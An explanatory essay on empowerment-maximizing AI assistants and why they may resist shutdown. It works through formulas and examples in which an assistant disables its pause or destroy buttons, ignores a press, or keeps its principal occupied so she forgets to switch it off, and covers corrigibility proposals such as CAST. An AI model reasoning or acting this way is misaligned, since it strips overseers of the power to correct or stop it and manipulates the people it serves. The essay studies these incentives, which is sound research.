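# Why an empowerment-maximizing assistant may resist being shut down

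## Assistants that enlarge a person's options, and the problem of switching them off

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system that chooses actions to increase what its principal, the person or group it works for, is able to do. Most designs for helpful AI estimate what the principal wants and then work towards it. An empowerment-maximizing assistant clears obstacles and provides tools without making that estimate, and it leaves the choice of goals to the principal. Since 2020, researchers have built small versions for video games and computer programming.

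A useful assistant widens the principal's options, so switching it off usually narrows them. An assistant that scores its actions by their effect on those options may therefore have an incentive to stay on when the principal wants it off. Researchers disagree about how strong that incentive is and what would remove it.

### Measuring what a person can do

Empowerment has a technical meaning here. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure of control that would fit any creature or machine. They asked what a bacterium's sugar supply has in common with a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance, and answered that each gives its owner more options. To put a number on options they turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. The capacity of a line is the most information that a receiver can get about what the sender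 sent. Klyubin and colleagues treated an action as the message sent and its result as the message received:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information that S′ gives about A. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) over the available actions, so empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do. It is high when an onlooker who saw only the resulting state could tell which of many actions the person had picked. It is zero when the person's choice makes no difference to that state.

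In the 2005 definition, S′ was a reading of the agent's own sensor, but work on assistants generally uses the state of the world. The forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives a good reason for the change. Under the sensor definition, an agent in front of a mirror scores very well because it sees all its movements reflected, even though it controls nothing important.

When every action has one certain result, the formula becomes very simple. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that it reduces to the logarithm of the number of different outcomes within reach. With logarithms to base 2:

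- 2 certain outcomes: log2 2 = 1 bit
- 8 certain outcomes: log2 8 = 3 bits
- 16 certain outcomes: log2 16 = 4 bits

One bit is a free choice between two certain outcomes, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another bit. Going from 2 outcomes to 4 therefore adds as much as going from 8 to 16. Actions that lead to the same outcome count as one.

Empowerment is harder to calculate when actions have random results. Mutual information equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the result before the action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In a lift with two buttons for two floors, each button might send the lift to the wrong floor one time in ten. A passenger who presses both buttons equally often ends up on each floor equally often, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Knowing which button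 was pressed still leaves −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. The passenger's empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked.

If the lift picks a floor by coin toss whichever button the passenger presses, both terms equal 1 and empowerment is zero, although the lift still goes to both floors. If one button works perfectly and the other tosses the coin, the best mix of presses gives about 0.32 bits. Empowerment therefore increases with how reliably a person can control the outcome, and a wide range of possible outcomes adds nothing by itself.

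### The case against guessing what people want

The usual alternative is to watch a person, infer the goal behind their behaviour and help with that goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that this is difficult because people pursue their own goals imperfectly, may not know them, and change their minds. Heitzig and Potham (2026), who measure empowerment by how many goals a person can attain and how reliably, add in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that goals are "non-identifiable", meaning that the same behaviour fits more than one set of goals. For example, someone who takes the long way to the shop may enjoy the walk or may not know the short cut, and an observer who sees only the walk cannot tell which.

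An assistant could ask questions, but these interrupt the person, and in some work, such as writing code, the interruptions can outweigh the benefit of the help.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measured how well a robot helps a person when it is wrong about the person's goal. In the simulation, a person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that were too heavy for the person to move but that a robot could shift. One version of the robot inferred the person's destination from a list of two candidates. When the true destination was on the list, the person reached it in every trial, in 2.6 steps on average. When it was missing, the success rate fell to 55%, and when the robot treated every square as a candidate, the rate was 50%. In the failed trials, the robot pushed a block onto the person's destination, and the person stopped beside it and waited, which gave the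 robot nothing more to infer from. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment succeeded every time but was slower, at 4.8 steps.

Du and colleagues conclude from this that an assistant should infer the person's goal when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and consider empowerment when it is not. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* goes much further. It argues that a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values, because power is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI that gives people power serves them whatever they turn out to value.

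A theorem gives this some support. Myers and colleagues consider a person who is more likely to pick better actions than worse ones, who can eventually reach every state of the world, and whose possible goals are spread evenly over those states. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, the person's empowerment gives a lower bound on their average reward, and that this bound rises with empowerment. But the average is over all the goals the person might have, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a particular person with a particular goal, and pursuing some goals reduces a person's options. In an example from Myers and colleagues, a couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs families for that reason. Switching off a useful assistant likewise leaves a person with fewer options, and it may still be what that person wants.

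### How researchers have built such assistants

Computing channel capacity exactly is practical only in tiny worlds, so working systems use a substitute. Du and colleagues simulated ten random sequences of actions from the current state and took the variance of the final positions. A large variance means that many different places are still within reach. They multiplied this variance by a small weight and added it to the assistant's other reward.

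Du and colleagues tested the method, AvE ("Assistance via Empowerment"), on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls without knowing where the flags were. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose training included the empowerment term, mostly because the flight was steadier. When they weighted empowerment too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented any landing. This fits the measure, because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground. It is a small, harmless example of an assistant preserving a person's options in a way that defeats the person's goal.

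Random simulations stop being informative in larger worlds. Myers and colleagues instead trained neural networks to predict the future both from the current situation alone and from the situation together with the person's latest action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence it has, and the larger the assistant's reward. This "effective empowerment" measures the influence people have when they act as they normally do, whereas Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the maximum influence over everything a person could do.

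In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the empowerment-maximizing assistant did better than its rivals. In the cramped kitchen layout, the team scored about 91 points with it, 69 with an assistant that moved at random, and 39 with one that inferred rewards. The large gap between the last two suggests that inferring rewards can go badly wrong. The assistants were tested with programs that imitated human players, so the results don't show how well they would work with real people.

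The third method, Empower, works on language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Ellis, Myers and colleagues observe that a programmer typing boilerplate exercises very little control, because anyone could have predicted the text. Empower takes a finished program and cuts it off at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable each longer stretch of the continuation is, and Empower keeps the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant trains only on that stretch, so it learns to write the obvious part and stop where a real decision begins.

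Ellis and colleagues compared this assistant with an untrained one, capped at 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion, in a double-blind study of 18 people. Asked which they would rather use in practice, 78% chose Empower. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a difference the paper reports as a "31% higher" acceptance rate. Empower also interrupted less, with about 208 suggestions per person against 333. This is decent evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point, but thin evidence about empowerment in general, because each participant worked on one of two short Python problems and participants ignored more than nine in ten of each assistant's suggestions.

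None of the three systems could affect its own off switch. Empower hardly looks ahead, since it learns by imitating selected text and its training does not reward it for still running later. The shutdown problem applies to a more capable assistant that plans over a long period and accurately predicts what will happen to its principal once it stops.

### Why an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay on

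Shutdown means stopping the assistant, either reversibly (a pause) or permanently (destroying it). The worry that a machine might work against its own shutdown is older than the idea of empowering assistants, and it does not depend on machines having fear or a survival instinct. In an example that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made famous, a robot has the single task of fetching coffee. If the robot can foresee that it won't fetch coffee once someone switches it off, the task alone gives it a reason to keep the switch out of reach.

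Stephen Omohundro made the general point in 2008, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, put it in terms of utility functions, which assign a score to each outcome. For almost any such function, an agent that maximizes the score can score higher by continuing to operate. This is true even if its designers have good intentions. Suppose they build an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct any misbehavior by voicing their displeasure. The agent may discover that drugs produce the most satisfaction. Shutting it down would stop it from drugging people and lower its score, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it fully understands that the designers meant something else.

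*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) breaks the argument that agents will resist shutdown into three steps: for a wide range of goals and situations, staying in operation raises the chance of reaching the goal; agents with those goals are therefore likely to preserve themselves; and they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects to the move from the first step to the second. An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, so showing that staying on serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set. The objection is sound, but it has less force against an assistant whose only goal is its principal's empowerment, because such an assistant has no separate goal of respecting the principal's wishes that could weigh against staying on. It remains to be shown whether staying on would in fact increase the principal's empowerment.

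An agent that maximizes its own empowerment has a direct reason to resist being shut down. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and note that maximizing empowerment produces an aversion to dying. An assistant that maximizes its principal's empowerment has no such direct stake in its own survival. It has a reason to stay on only if the principal could do less without it.

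Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts outside correction, including shutdown. A corrigible agent must also refrain from deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair a broken safety switch or at least report it, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Under this definition, resisting shutdown includes disabling the switch, ignoring a press, and arranging for nobody to press it. Simple machines can meet these requirements easily. Soares and colleagues see the difficulty in agents autonomous and intelligent enough to consider such resistance.

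Suppose a woman who can no longer drive relies on an assistant to get around. With its help she can spend the afternoon at any of sixteen places in town, but alone and on foot she can reach only two. By the measure of Klyubin and colleagues, she has 4 bits of empowerment with the assistant running and 1 bit without it. One day she reaches for the switch to turn it off, perhaps because it took her to the wrong clinic last week or because she wants the house to be quiet. The assistant could lock the switch, or it could mention, truthfully, that the library closes at five and keep her busy until she forgets about the switch. If it does neither, her empowerment falls by 3 bits. Since the assistant was built only to raise her empowerment, it may have a reason to stop her.

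## The view that the incentive to stay on is built in

Whether the assistant has a reason to stop the woman from switching it off depends on how it counts her options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bus now runs past her house, so that alone she can reach four places instead of two. With the assistant running, she can still reach sixteen. That is 4 bits with help and 2 bits without it. A working switch also lets her spend an afternoon with the assistant off, which brings the total to 17 outcomes, or log2 17 ≈ 4.09 bits.

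An assistant that counts these options once, today, has no objection to the switch, because removing it would take her from 4.09 bits down to 4. Now suppose that the assistant decides tonight whether to disable the switch, and that it scores the options she will have tomorrow. It predicts that she will press the switch before morning with probability p. The two choices score as follows:

- Leave the switch in place: (1 − p) × 4.09 + p × 2
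- Remove the switch: 4

If p is 1%, leaving the switch in place scores 4.07, so the assistant leaves it alone. If p is 10%, leaving it in place scores only 3.88, so the assistant removes it. The two choices score the same when p is about 4%.

Whatever the numbers, adding the switch in the one-off count can raise the woman's empowerment or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. This is because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways she could mix her actions, and one of those ways is never pressing the switch. Looking further ahead doesn't change this by itself. If the assistant counts everything she could do over the next month, the count still includes every plan in which she leaves the switch alone.

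The conflict therefore arises only if the assistant cares about the options that the person it helps will have later, and weights those options by what it expects her to do. An assistant that plans by averaging over predicted futures does both.

A permanent shutdown makes the conflict much sharper. Planning systems usually apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next period counts relative to this one. Suppose the assistant adds up the woman's empowerment, in bits, over all future days with a discount factor of 0.99, and that pressing the switch destroys the assistant. The switch adds 0.09 bits each day it exists, while a press reduces her empowerment by about 2 bits on every day afterwards. The assistant then removes the switch once the predicted chance of a press exceeds about 0.04% a day.

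How badly she wants the assistant off makes no difference to this sum, because "off" is one outcome among 17 and counts the same as a trip to the library. The switch also loses value as the assistant becomes more useful, because one more outcome adds only 0.0014 bits for someone who already has 1,000. If that person would fall to four outcomes without help, the assistant in the overnight example would remove the switch at a predicted 0.02% chance of being switched off.

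The legal study *The Law of Stop* (2026) also reports the general prediction that goal-directed systems will resist shutdown. For most such systems, this is hard to check on paper because nobody can write down the goal precisely. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has a precisely defined goal, so researchers can calculate when it would resist.

### Keeping the switch, obeying it and influencing its use

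The overnight example is about whether the assistant leaves a working switch in place. An assistant that does so could still ignore the switch when someone presses it, or make sure no one ever presses it, and the incentives differ in each case.

Suppose the woman has just pressed the switch, but the assistant is able to carry on regardless. She will have 2 bits tomorrow if it stops and 4 if it carries on. The probability p no longer matters because the press has already happened, so ignoring it scores 2 bits higher however rare presses are. But the switch gives her a 17th outcome, and the extra 0.09 bits, only if the assistant will obey it. The assistant may therefore have a reason today to want its future self to obey, and lose that reason once she presses the switch. A switch that physically cuts the power removes this difficulty because it leaves the assistant nothing to decide.

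The incentive to influence the woman is harder to remove. With a working switch that the assistant obeys, the score is 4.09 − 2.09p, so each percentage-point reduction in p adds about 0.02 bits, however low p already is. The assistant gets the highest score, 4.09 bits, when the switch works and nobody ever presses it. Disabling the switch yields only 4 bits. On these numbers, an assistant that can keep the woman occupied until she forgets about the switch scores higher than one that disables it, and the switch would still work if an engineer tested it.

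Formal definitions of the shutdown problem treat these behaviours separately for this reason. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so leaves them worse off. An assistant that thinks it is helping has no reason to cause a press, so only prevention matters in the woman's case. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, likewise rule out inappropriate influence on the human overseer. An assistant that obeys every press but works to make presses rare fails to meet either set of requirements.

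### Measuring power by goals

The most detailed calculation of the incentive comes from Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (August 2025), revised in August 2026 as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Both versions contain a model of an assistant with a pause button and a destroy button. The revision states the result as Proposition 10, with the derivation in an appendix.

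Heitzig and Potham don't use channel capacity. They begin with a list of goals that a person might have, and ask for each goal how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. Call this C(g), the attainment capability for goal g. It takes into account how the assistant and other people behave, and how well the person chooses, and it counts late success for slightly less than early success. The person's power, in bits, is then:

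I = log2 of the sum over all goals g of C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta), which is greater than 1, penalizes unreliability. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. With ζ = 2, a goal the person is certain to attain adds 1 to the sum, while a goal with a 50% chance adds a quarter. The sum can be read as an effective number of goals, and the logarithm converts it to bits. When every goal is certain, the result matches the older measure.

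The two measures differ when results are uncertain. In the lift whose buttons work nine times in ten, a passenger who cares only about reaching a particular floor has two goals with a capability of 0.9 each. The effective number of goals is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, which gives 0.70 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of channel capacity. In the lift that picks a floor by coin toss, the effective number is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, which gives −1 bit, compared with a channel capacity of zero. A negative figure means that chance decides between outcomes the person cares about.

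Adding an option can lower this measure but never lowers channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham model people who choose less accurately when they have more options, and show that an assistant would limit the number of options it offers them. If a person always chooses perfectly, an extra option lowers neither measure.

The assistant doesn't maximize bits directly. When it has one principal, its score for a single period is:

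−(effective number of goals)^(−ξη)

The parameter ξ (xi) controls how strongly the score penalizes inequality between people, and η (eta) controls how strongly it penalizes swings in power over time. Both are positive. If both equal 1, the exponent is −1 and the score is −1 divided by the effective number of goals. Scores are negative, and the best possible score is close to zero.

Under this rule, the same loss lowers the score more when the person has less to begin with. A fall from 100 goals to 90 lowers it by 0.0011, and a fall from 20 goals to 10 lowers it by 0.05, about 45 times as much. The assistant adds up the expected scores of all future periods, applying its discount factor. Both elements of the conflict are therefore present, since later periods count and the assistant weights them by predicted behaviour.

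### The pause button and the destroy button

In the model, the principal can attain goals worth an effective number of y while the assistant is running, and a smaller number x when it is not. A pause button stops the assistant until the principal restarts it, and a destroy button stops it for good. Each button that works adds one to the number of goals, because the principal can now also bring about a pause or a destruction. This gives six states:

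| State of the assistant | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|
| Running, neither button works | y |
| Running, pause button works | y + 1 |
| Running, both buttons work | y + 2 |
| Paused, pause button works | x + 1 |
| Paused, both buttons work | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | x |

The assistant can connect or disconnect the buttons in any period when it is running and the principal presses nothing. It can do nothing while paused. In each period, the assistant expects the principal to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q. The chance that it will be paused in the next period is p whether or not it is paused now, so at p = 0.05 a pause lasts barely more than one period on average.

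Since the situation looks the same whenever the assistant is running, it does best to stick to one policy. It can disable both buttons, keep only the pause button, or keep both. Heitzig and Potham call the resulting long-run scores W0, W1 and W2. Writing γ for the discount factor and α for the exponent −ξη, their formulas are:

- Disable both buttons: W0 = −y^α / (1 − γ)
- Keep only the pause button: W1 = −[(1 − γp)(y + 1)^α + γp(x + 1)^α] / (1 − γ)
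- Keep both buttons: W2 = −[(1 − γp)(y + 2)^α + γp(x + 2)^α + γq·x^α / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ + γq)

W0 sums the same score over all future periods. W1 is a weighted average of running and paused periods, with one goal added to each for the button. W2 adds a term for destruction, which leaves x goals and no buttons in every later period.

Heitzig and Potham work through a case with y = 100, x = 90, a discount factor of 0.99 and an exponent of −1. The assistant is moderately useful here, since its principal could attain nine-tenths as much without it. Disabling both buttons scores −1/100 in each period, which adds up to W0 = −1. If the assistant keeps the pause button and p is 0.05, the average score per period is 0.9505 × (−1/101) + 0.0495 × (−1/91), or −0.009955, which adds up to W1 = −0.9955. That is closer to zero, so the pause button stays. Other values of p and q give the following results:

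| p (pause) | q (destroy) | Disable both | Keep pause only | Keep both | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | −1.0000 | −0.9955 | −0.9916 | Keep both |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.0000 | −0.9955 | −1.0481 | Keep pause only |
| 0.10 | 0.0005 | −1.0000 | −1.0009 | −0.9966 | Keep both |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −1.0000 | −1.0009 | −1.0507 | Disable both |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | −1.0000 | −1.0116 | −1.0560 | Disable both |

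Having the pause button improves the score by 1/100 − 1/101, or about 0.0001, in each period. A pause worsens it by 1/91 − 1/101, or about 0.0011, eleven times as much. The button therefore gives a net gain only if the assistant expects to be paused in fewer than about one period in eleven.

The condition for keeping the destroy button is much stricter. Having the button also improves the score by about 0.0001 in each period, but destruction lowers the score by about 0.0012 in every later period, for a total of about 0.11 with a discount factor of 0.99. At p = 0.05, the assistant keeps the destroy button only if q is below about 0.0009, or fewer than one expected use in about 1,100 periods.

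When p is between about 9% and 19%, the assistant keeps either both buttons or neither. The pause button is no longer worth keeping on its own, but if destruction is very unlikely, the two extra goals from having both buttons can still outweigh the loss from the pauses. Above 19%, they no longer outweigh it, and the assistant disables both buttons whatever the value of q.

Proposition 10 states that for most combinations of parameters the assistant will disable the destroy button, and that it will keep the pause button unless p, q or the gap between y and x is too large. Its most awkward consequence is that the assistant has the strongest reason to disable the pause button for the people who use it most. Someone who switches the assistant off in most periods, perhaps for privacy, has a p close to 1.

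### What makes the incentive stronger

The one-in-eleven figure applies to an assistant that adds only a little to what its principal can do. If the principal could attain 50 goals without the assistant instead of 90, the same formulas imply that the pause button stays in place only while p is below about 1%. At 10 goals, the limit is about 0.12%. People are likely to rely most on the assistants that help them most, and those assistants have the least tolerance for being paused.

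How far ahead the assistant looks affects its tolerance for destruction much more than its tolerance for pauses. If the discount factor were 0.9 instead of 0.99, the assistant would tolerate a destruction rate of about 0.9% per period, roughly ten times as high. The pause rate it would tolerate rises only from 9% to 10%, because a pause in this model ends almost as soon as it starts. If pauses lasted ten periods on average, the same calculation would put the limit for p at about 1.1%. Such an assistant would therefore treat a pause of several months for an investigation much more like destruction than like the pauses in the table.

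The formulas also imply that an assistant may disable its destroy button even when it is no help at all. If x and y are both 100, the principal loses nothing when the assistant stops. Yet with q at 1%, the assistant still disables the button, though by a tiny margin. Once someone has used the destroy button, the principal can never pause or destroy the assistant again, and the model counts that as a loss of two options. This is a quirk of treating each button as a goal in its own right and deserves little weight, but it does show that the assistant's resistance to destruction comes partly from the counting rule, not just from the value of its help.

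Heitzig and Potham find the same pattern in an example unrelated to shutdown, where the assistant can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. For a person with 100 goals and a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant hands over the pill only if it expects the probability that the person will take it to be below about one in a million per period. The assistant treats its own destroy button the same way, because using it would permanently remove other options. Most people would be glad if an assistant withheld the pill, but the formula that makes it do so also makes it disable its destroy button.

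Some researchers have considered self-protection desirable. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws with empowerment. They wanted a robot that would keep itself working, protect its human partner and follow that partner's lead. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant built on their measure to protect its own existence and sometimes to refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They leave open whether this is undesirable, since the assistant would do it only where it increases human power as they measure it.

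### Two problems with the published figures

The two versions of the model differ on how readily the assistant would disable the pause button. For p = q = 0.01 and y = 100, with the same discount factor and exponent as before, the 2025 supplement puts the threshold at x ≈ 1. At that threshold, the assistant disables both buttons only if its principal's unaided power is very small, as Heitzig and Potham concluded. The 2026 formulas put the threshold at about 49.

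The difference arises because the 2025 supplement, in comparing keeping both buttons with disabling both, multiplies the loss from destruction by an extra factor of γp, which is about 0.01 here. This has the same effect as counting the loss only when destruction follows a pause, and not when the assistant is destroyed while running. It makes keeping both buttons look far better than it is. Without the extra factor, the 2025 expressions also give about 49. The correction matters for the argument because 49 goals is far from helplessness. An assistant that roughly doubles what its principal can do, and expects a pause in one period out of a hundred, already has a reason to disable the pause button.

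The other problem is that the 2026 appendix labels x and y as power in bits, but its formulas treat them as effective numbers of goals, as the 2025 supplement did explicitly. If x and y were in bits, going from 90 to 100 would multiply the number of goals by 1,024, and each button would double that number instead of adding one to it. The pause button would then survive only while p stayed below about 0.1%. The limit of one in eleven, which the 2026 appendix reports from a numerical simulation, fits only if x and y are numbers of goals.

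### How strongly the assistant would act on it

The scores in the table are close together. At p = 0.05, keeping the pause button scores −0.9955 and disabling it scores −1, a difference of less than half a percent. The derivation assumes that the assistant always takes the best option, so any difference, however small, determines its choice.

Heitzig and Potham recommend an assistant that maximizes only "softly", choosing better options more often but not always the best one. A parameter sets how strongly it favours better options, and in a small simulation in 2025 they raised it to 5. If an assistant with that setting chose between two lasting policies, the odds of it picking one over the other would be the ratio of their scores raised to the fifth power. It would favour keeping the pause button over disabling it by only about 1.02 to 1. With q at 1%, it would favour keeping only the pause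 button over keeping both by about 1.3 to 1.

At these values, a soft maximizer would leave its destroy button connected a good part of the time. It would also disable its pause button nearly half the time in a case where the objective favours keeping it. The softness weakens the incentives to resist and to cooperate equally. The margins are larger for a very useful assistant. With x = 10 and p = 0.05, keeping the pause button scores −1.39 and disabling both buttons scores −1, and the odds in favour of disabling both rise to about 5 to 1.

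The model also assumes obedience. Under the rules of the game, pressing a working button stops the assistant, so it can resist only by disconnecting a button beforehand. Elsewhere, Heitzig and Potham consider how the assistant responds to commands. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten and is fairly patient, the assistant in the 2026 version asks for confirmation once before carrying out an irreversible order. It eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal. But this calculation gives no weight to the person's power in later periods. If the discount factor in the button model is also set to zero, the assistant keeps both of its buttons, so the obedience result comes from the one setting in which the assistant would not have resisted shutdown anyway.

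The model also keeps p and q fixed, so the assistant cannot influence the principal. If it could, it would have an incentive to lower both values, because its best score, −0.98 in the worked case, comes from keeping both buttons in a world where nobody uses them. Heitzig and Potham accept that their objective can favour misleading people. In one example from 2025, two people each do best by cooperating if they expect the other to let them down. The assistant gets its highest score by making both of them expect this, so that both cooperate and each has a 75% chance of attaining their goal. That example concerns what people believe about each other, but the same reasoning could plausibly extend to what a principal believes about the assistant and whether it needs switching off.

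### Presses at a fixed rate

Fixing p and q also limits how much the model can explain about real shutdowns. The assistant expects a pause with the same probability in every period, whether its last piece of help went well or badly. Even if the principal pauses it ten times in a row, p, x and y don't change. The assistant never considers that the principal might be pressing the button because the help is worth less than the assistant thinks.

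*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models the same kind of choice with an AI that is unsure what its principal wants, contrasts a person switching a robot off with lightning doing so. Lightning strikes at random, so a strike is no evidence of whether the robot was doing a good job. A person who is not acting at random presses the switch for a reason, and the press is evidence of that reason. In Heitzig and Potham's model, shutdown by the principal is like lightning. It happens at a known rate and does a known amount of damage, so a sensible machine protects itself if it can do so with little sacrifice.

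The argument therefore depends entirely on the assistant's estimate of its own usefulness. If it knew that it was reducing its principal's options, so that y was smaller than x, it would keep both buttons under the same formulas. It resists only when it believes that it is helping, but it will resist just as firmly if that belief is wrong, and the principal's repeated attempts to switch it off will not change its mind. The remedies that Heitzig and Potham suggest, such as having the assistant plan for its own breakdown, leave that assumption in place.

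## The view that the power to stop the assistant is the power that counts

In Heitzig and Potham's model, stopping the assistant is one goal among about a hundred, so the assistant may give it up to protect the rest. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that an assistant should protect only its principal's power over the assistant itself, which covers understanding it, directing it, correcting its mistakes and stopping it. Harms called the proposal "Corrigibility as Singular Target", or CAST. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes how developers might train large language models this way.

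"Singular" means that the assistant has no other goal and does useful work only because its principal asks for it. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) recounts that researchers had long thought corrigibility desirable but unnatural, because a rational agent has a reason to keep its existing preferences. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms attributed much of the difficulty to the second goal in earlier designs, since almost any such goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. Harms would remove the second goal, whereas some designs keep it and rank a rule about shutdown above it.

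### An ignored order is a loss of power

Potham and Harms illustrate the idea with a principal who tells the assistant to draw pictures of cats. The principal's power to correct the assistant includes giving it spoken orders, and this order corrects the mistake of not drawing cats. Disobeying it "even just once" would disempower the principal. A foolish assistant might miss this and reason that obeying doesn't matter because cat pictures don't affect anyone's power to correct it. The assistant they describe instead checks for nasty side effects, starts drawing, and mentions that it is using up the art supplies.

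A stop order works the same way. When the woman in the earlier example presses the switch, the number of places she can reach falls from sixteen to four. Under CAST, this loss does not matter in itself. An assistant that kept running would take away her ability to stop it, which is the power it exists to protect. Potham and Harms conclude that self-preservation matters only because it keeps the assistant available as the principal's tool, and that a shutdown command overrides it immediately.

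Harms still expects a CAST assistant to generally prefer running to being off, since it can protect and obey its principal more easily while it runs. It should also defend itself against outsiders who try to change it. It doesn't manipulate its principal into keeping it on because its aversion to manipulating them is stronger than its preference for running. The proposal therefore needs a good account of manipulation, which turned out to be its weakest part.

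The proposal also produces an assistant with no morals of its own. In another example, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the assistant refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count the refusal as a failure of corrigibility. They want restraint to come from outside the assistant, through certified principals, audits, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. The technical limits are hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because they limit the principal's control.

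### A formula for power

Harms also tried to put the idea into mathematics. In his account, a person's values assign a score to every possible outcome, and a person has power if those values shape the world through the person's actions. The formula is a difference between two averages:

power = average of v(d) − average of v(d′)

1. Draw a set of values v from a fixed distribution Q, and let the person take an action that suits v.
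2. Draw a second set of values, v′, from Q. Let the world, including the assistant, respond to that action as if the person really held v′. Call the outcome d, and score it by v.
3. Now let the person act on v′, and let the world respond to that. Call the outcome d′, and score it by v as well.
4. Repeat for all possible draws, average each score, and subtract the second average from the first.

The first average is high if the world follows the person's action even when the action doesn't fit their real values. The second is a baseline that measures how good outcomes are according to v when v had no influence on them.

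Harms illustrates this with a queen who scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food nine times in ten. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her average score is 44.5. Subtracting the baseline of 13.3, the plain average of the three foods' scores, gives her a power of about 31. If the servants always bring what she ordered, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her body language instead, always bringing her favourite, her power is zero.

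The formula gives very different incentives from a count of options when applied to the woman and her switch. Suppose Q contains two equally likely sets of values. Under "help" she wants the assistant on, and under "quiet" she wants it off. She scores 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 otherwise, and she presses the switch only if she wants quiet.

- If the assistant obeys the switch, the first average is 1. The second is 0.5, because an outcome chosen by unrelated values suits her half the time. Her power is 0.5.
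- If the assistant ignores the switch, it stays on whatever she does. Both averages are 0.5 and her power is zero.
- If the assistant distracts her so that she presses only half the times she wants quiet, the first average is 0.75, the second is still 0.5, and her power is 0.25.

Under the option count in the previous section, every reduction in the chance of a press raised the assistant's score. Under this measure, a reduction lowers the score if it comes from weakening the link between what she wants and what she does. The assistant's forecast doesn't affect the score, even if it is certain that she will press the switch tomorrow or that she never will, because the formula still averages over the values in Q.

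Harms fixes Q in advance because, if Q were the assistant's actual estimate of her values, the assistant could increase her measured power by making her values more random. And if the assistant were certain of her values, v and v′ would always be the same and her measured power would always be zero. Harms suggests giving simpler sets of values more weight in Q, and admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

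### The shutdown button in one round and in many

Harms tested the formula on the toy problem that Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. The problem has three moves: the AI acts and may disable its shutdown button, the human acts and may press it, and the AI responds.

For this test, Harms first defined empowerment as the increase in expected power compared with an AI that does nothing. (This differs from the channel capacity of Klyubin and colleagues.) That alone would not discourage brainwashing, since an AI might increase a person's power by reshaping their values. Harms therefore multiplied it by a second term:

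corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Similarity compares the values the person is likely to have, given what the AI does, with those they would have had if it did nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 the more they differ.

Even when the AI is almost certain that the human wants it off, it doesn't switch itself off on its first move, because it could then no longer respond if the human asked for something else. In the woman's case, an assistant that switched itself off unasked would leave her with zero power, just like one that never stopped. The AI instead keeps the button working, helps the human express a choice, and shuts down when the human presses the button.

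This is the behaviour Harms wanted, but it occurs only when there is a single round and no work to do beforehand. The conflict returns when the AI maximizes the human's average power over many moments. It may then refuse to shut down, because a person who has destroyed an obedient assistant can't direct it the next day. Suppose the woman orders a permanent stop on the first of 30 days, and the formula scores each day's on-or-off state separately. If the assistant obeys, her power is 0.5 on that day and zero afterwards, an average of about 0.017. If it treats each press as a one-day pause, the average is 0.5.

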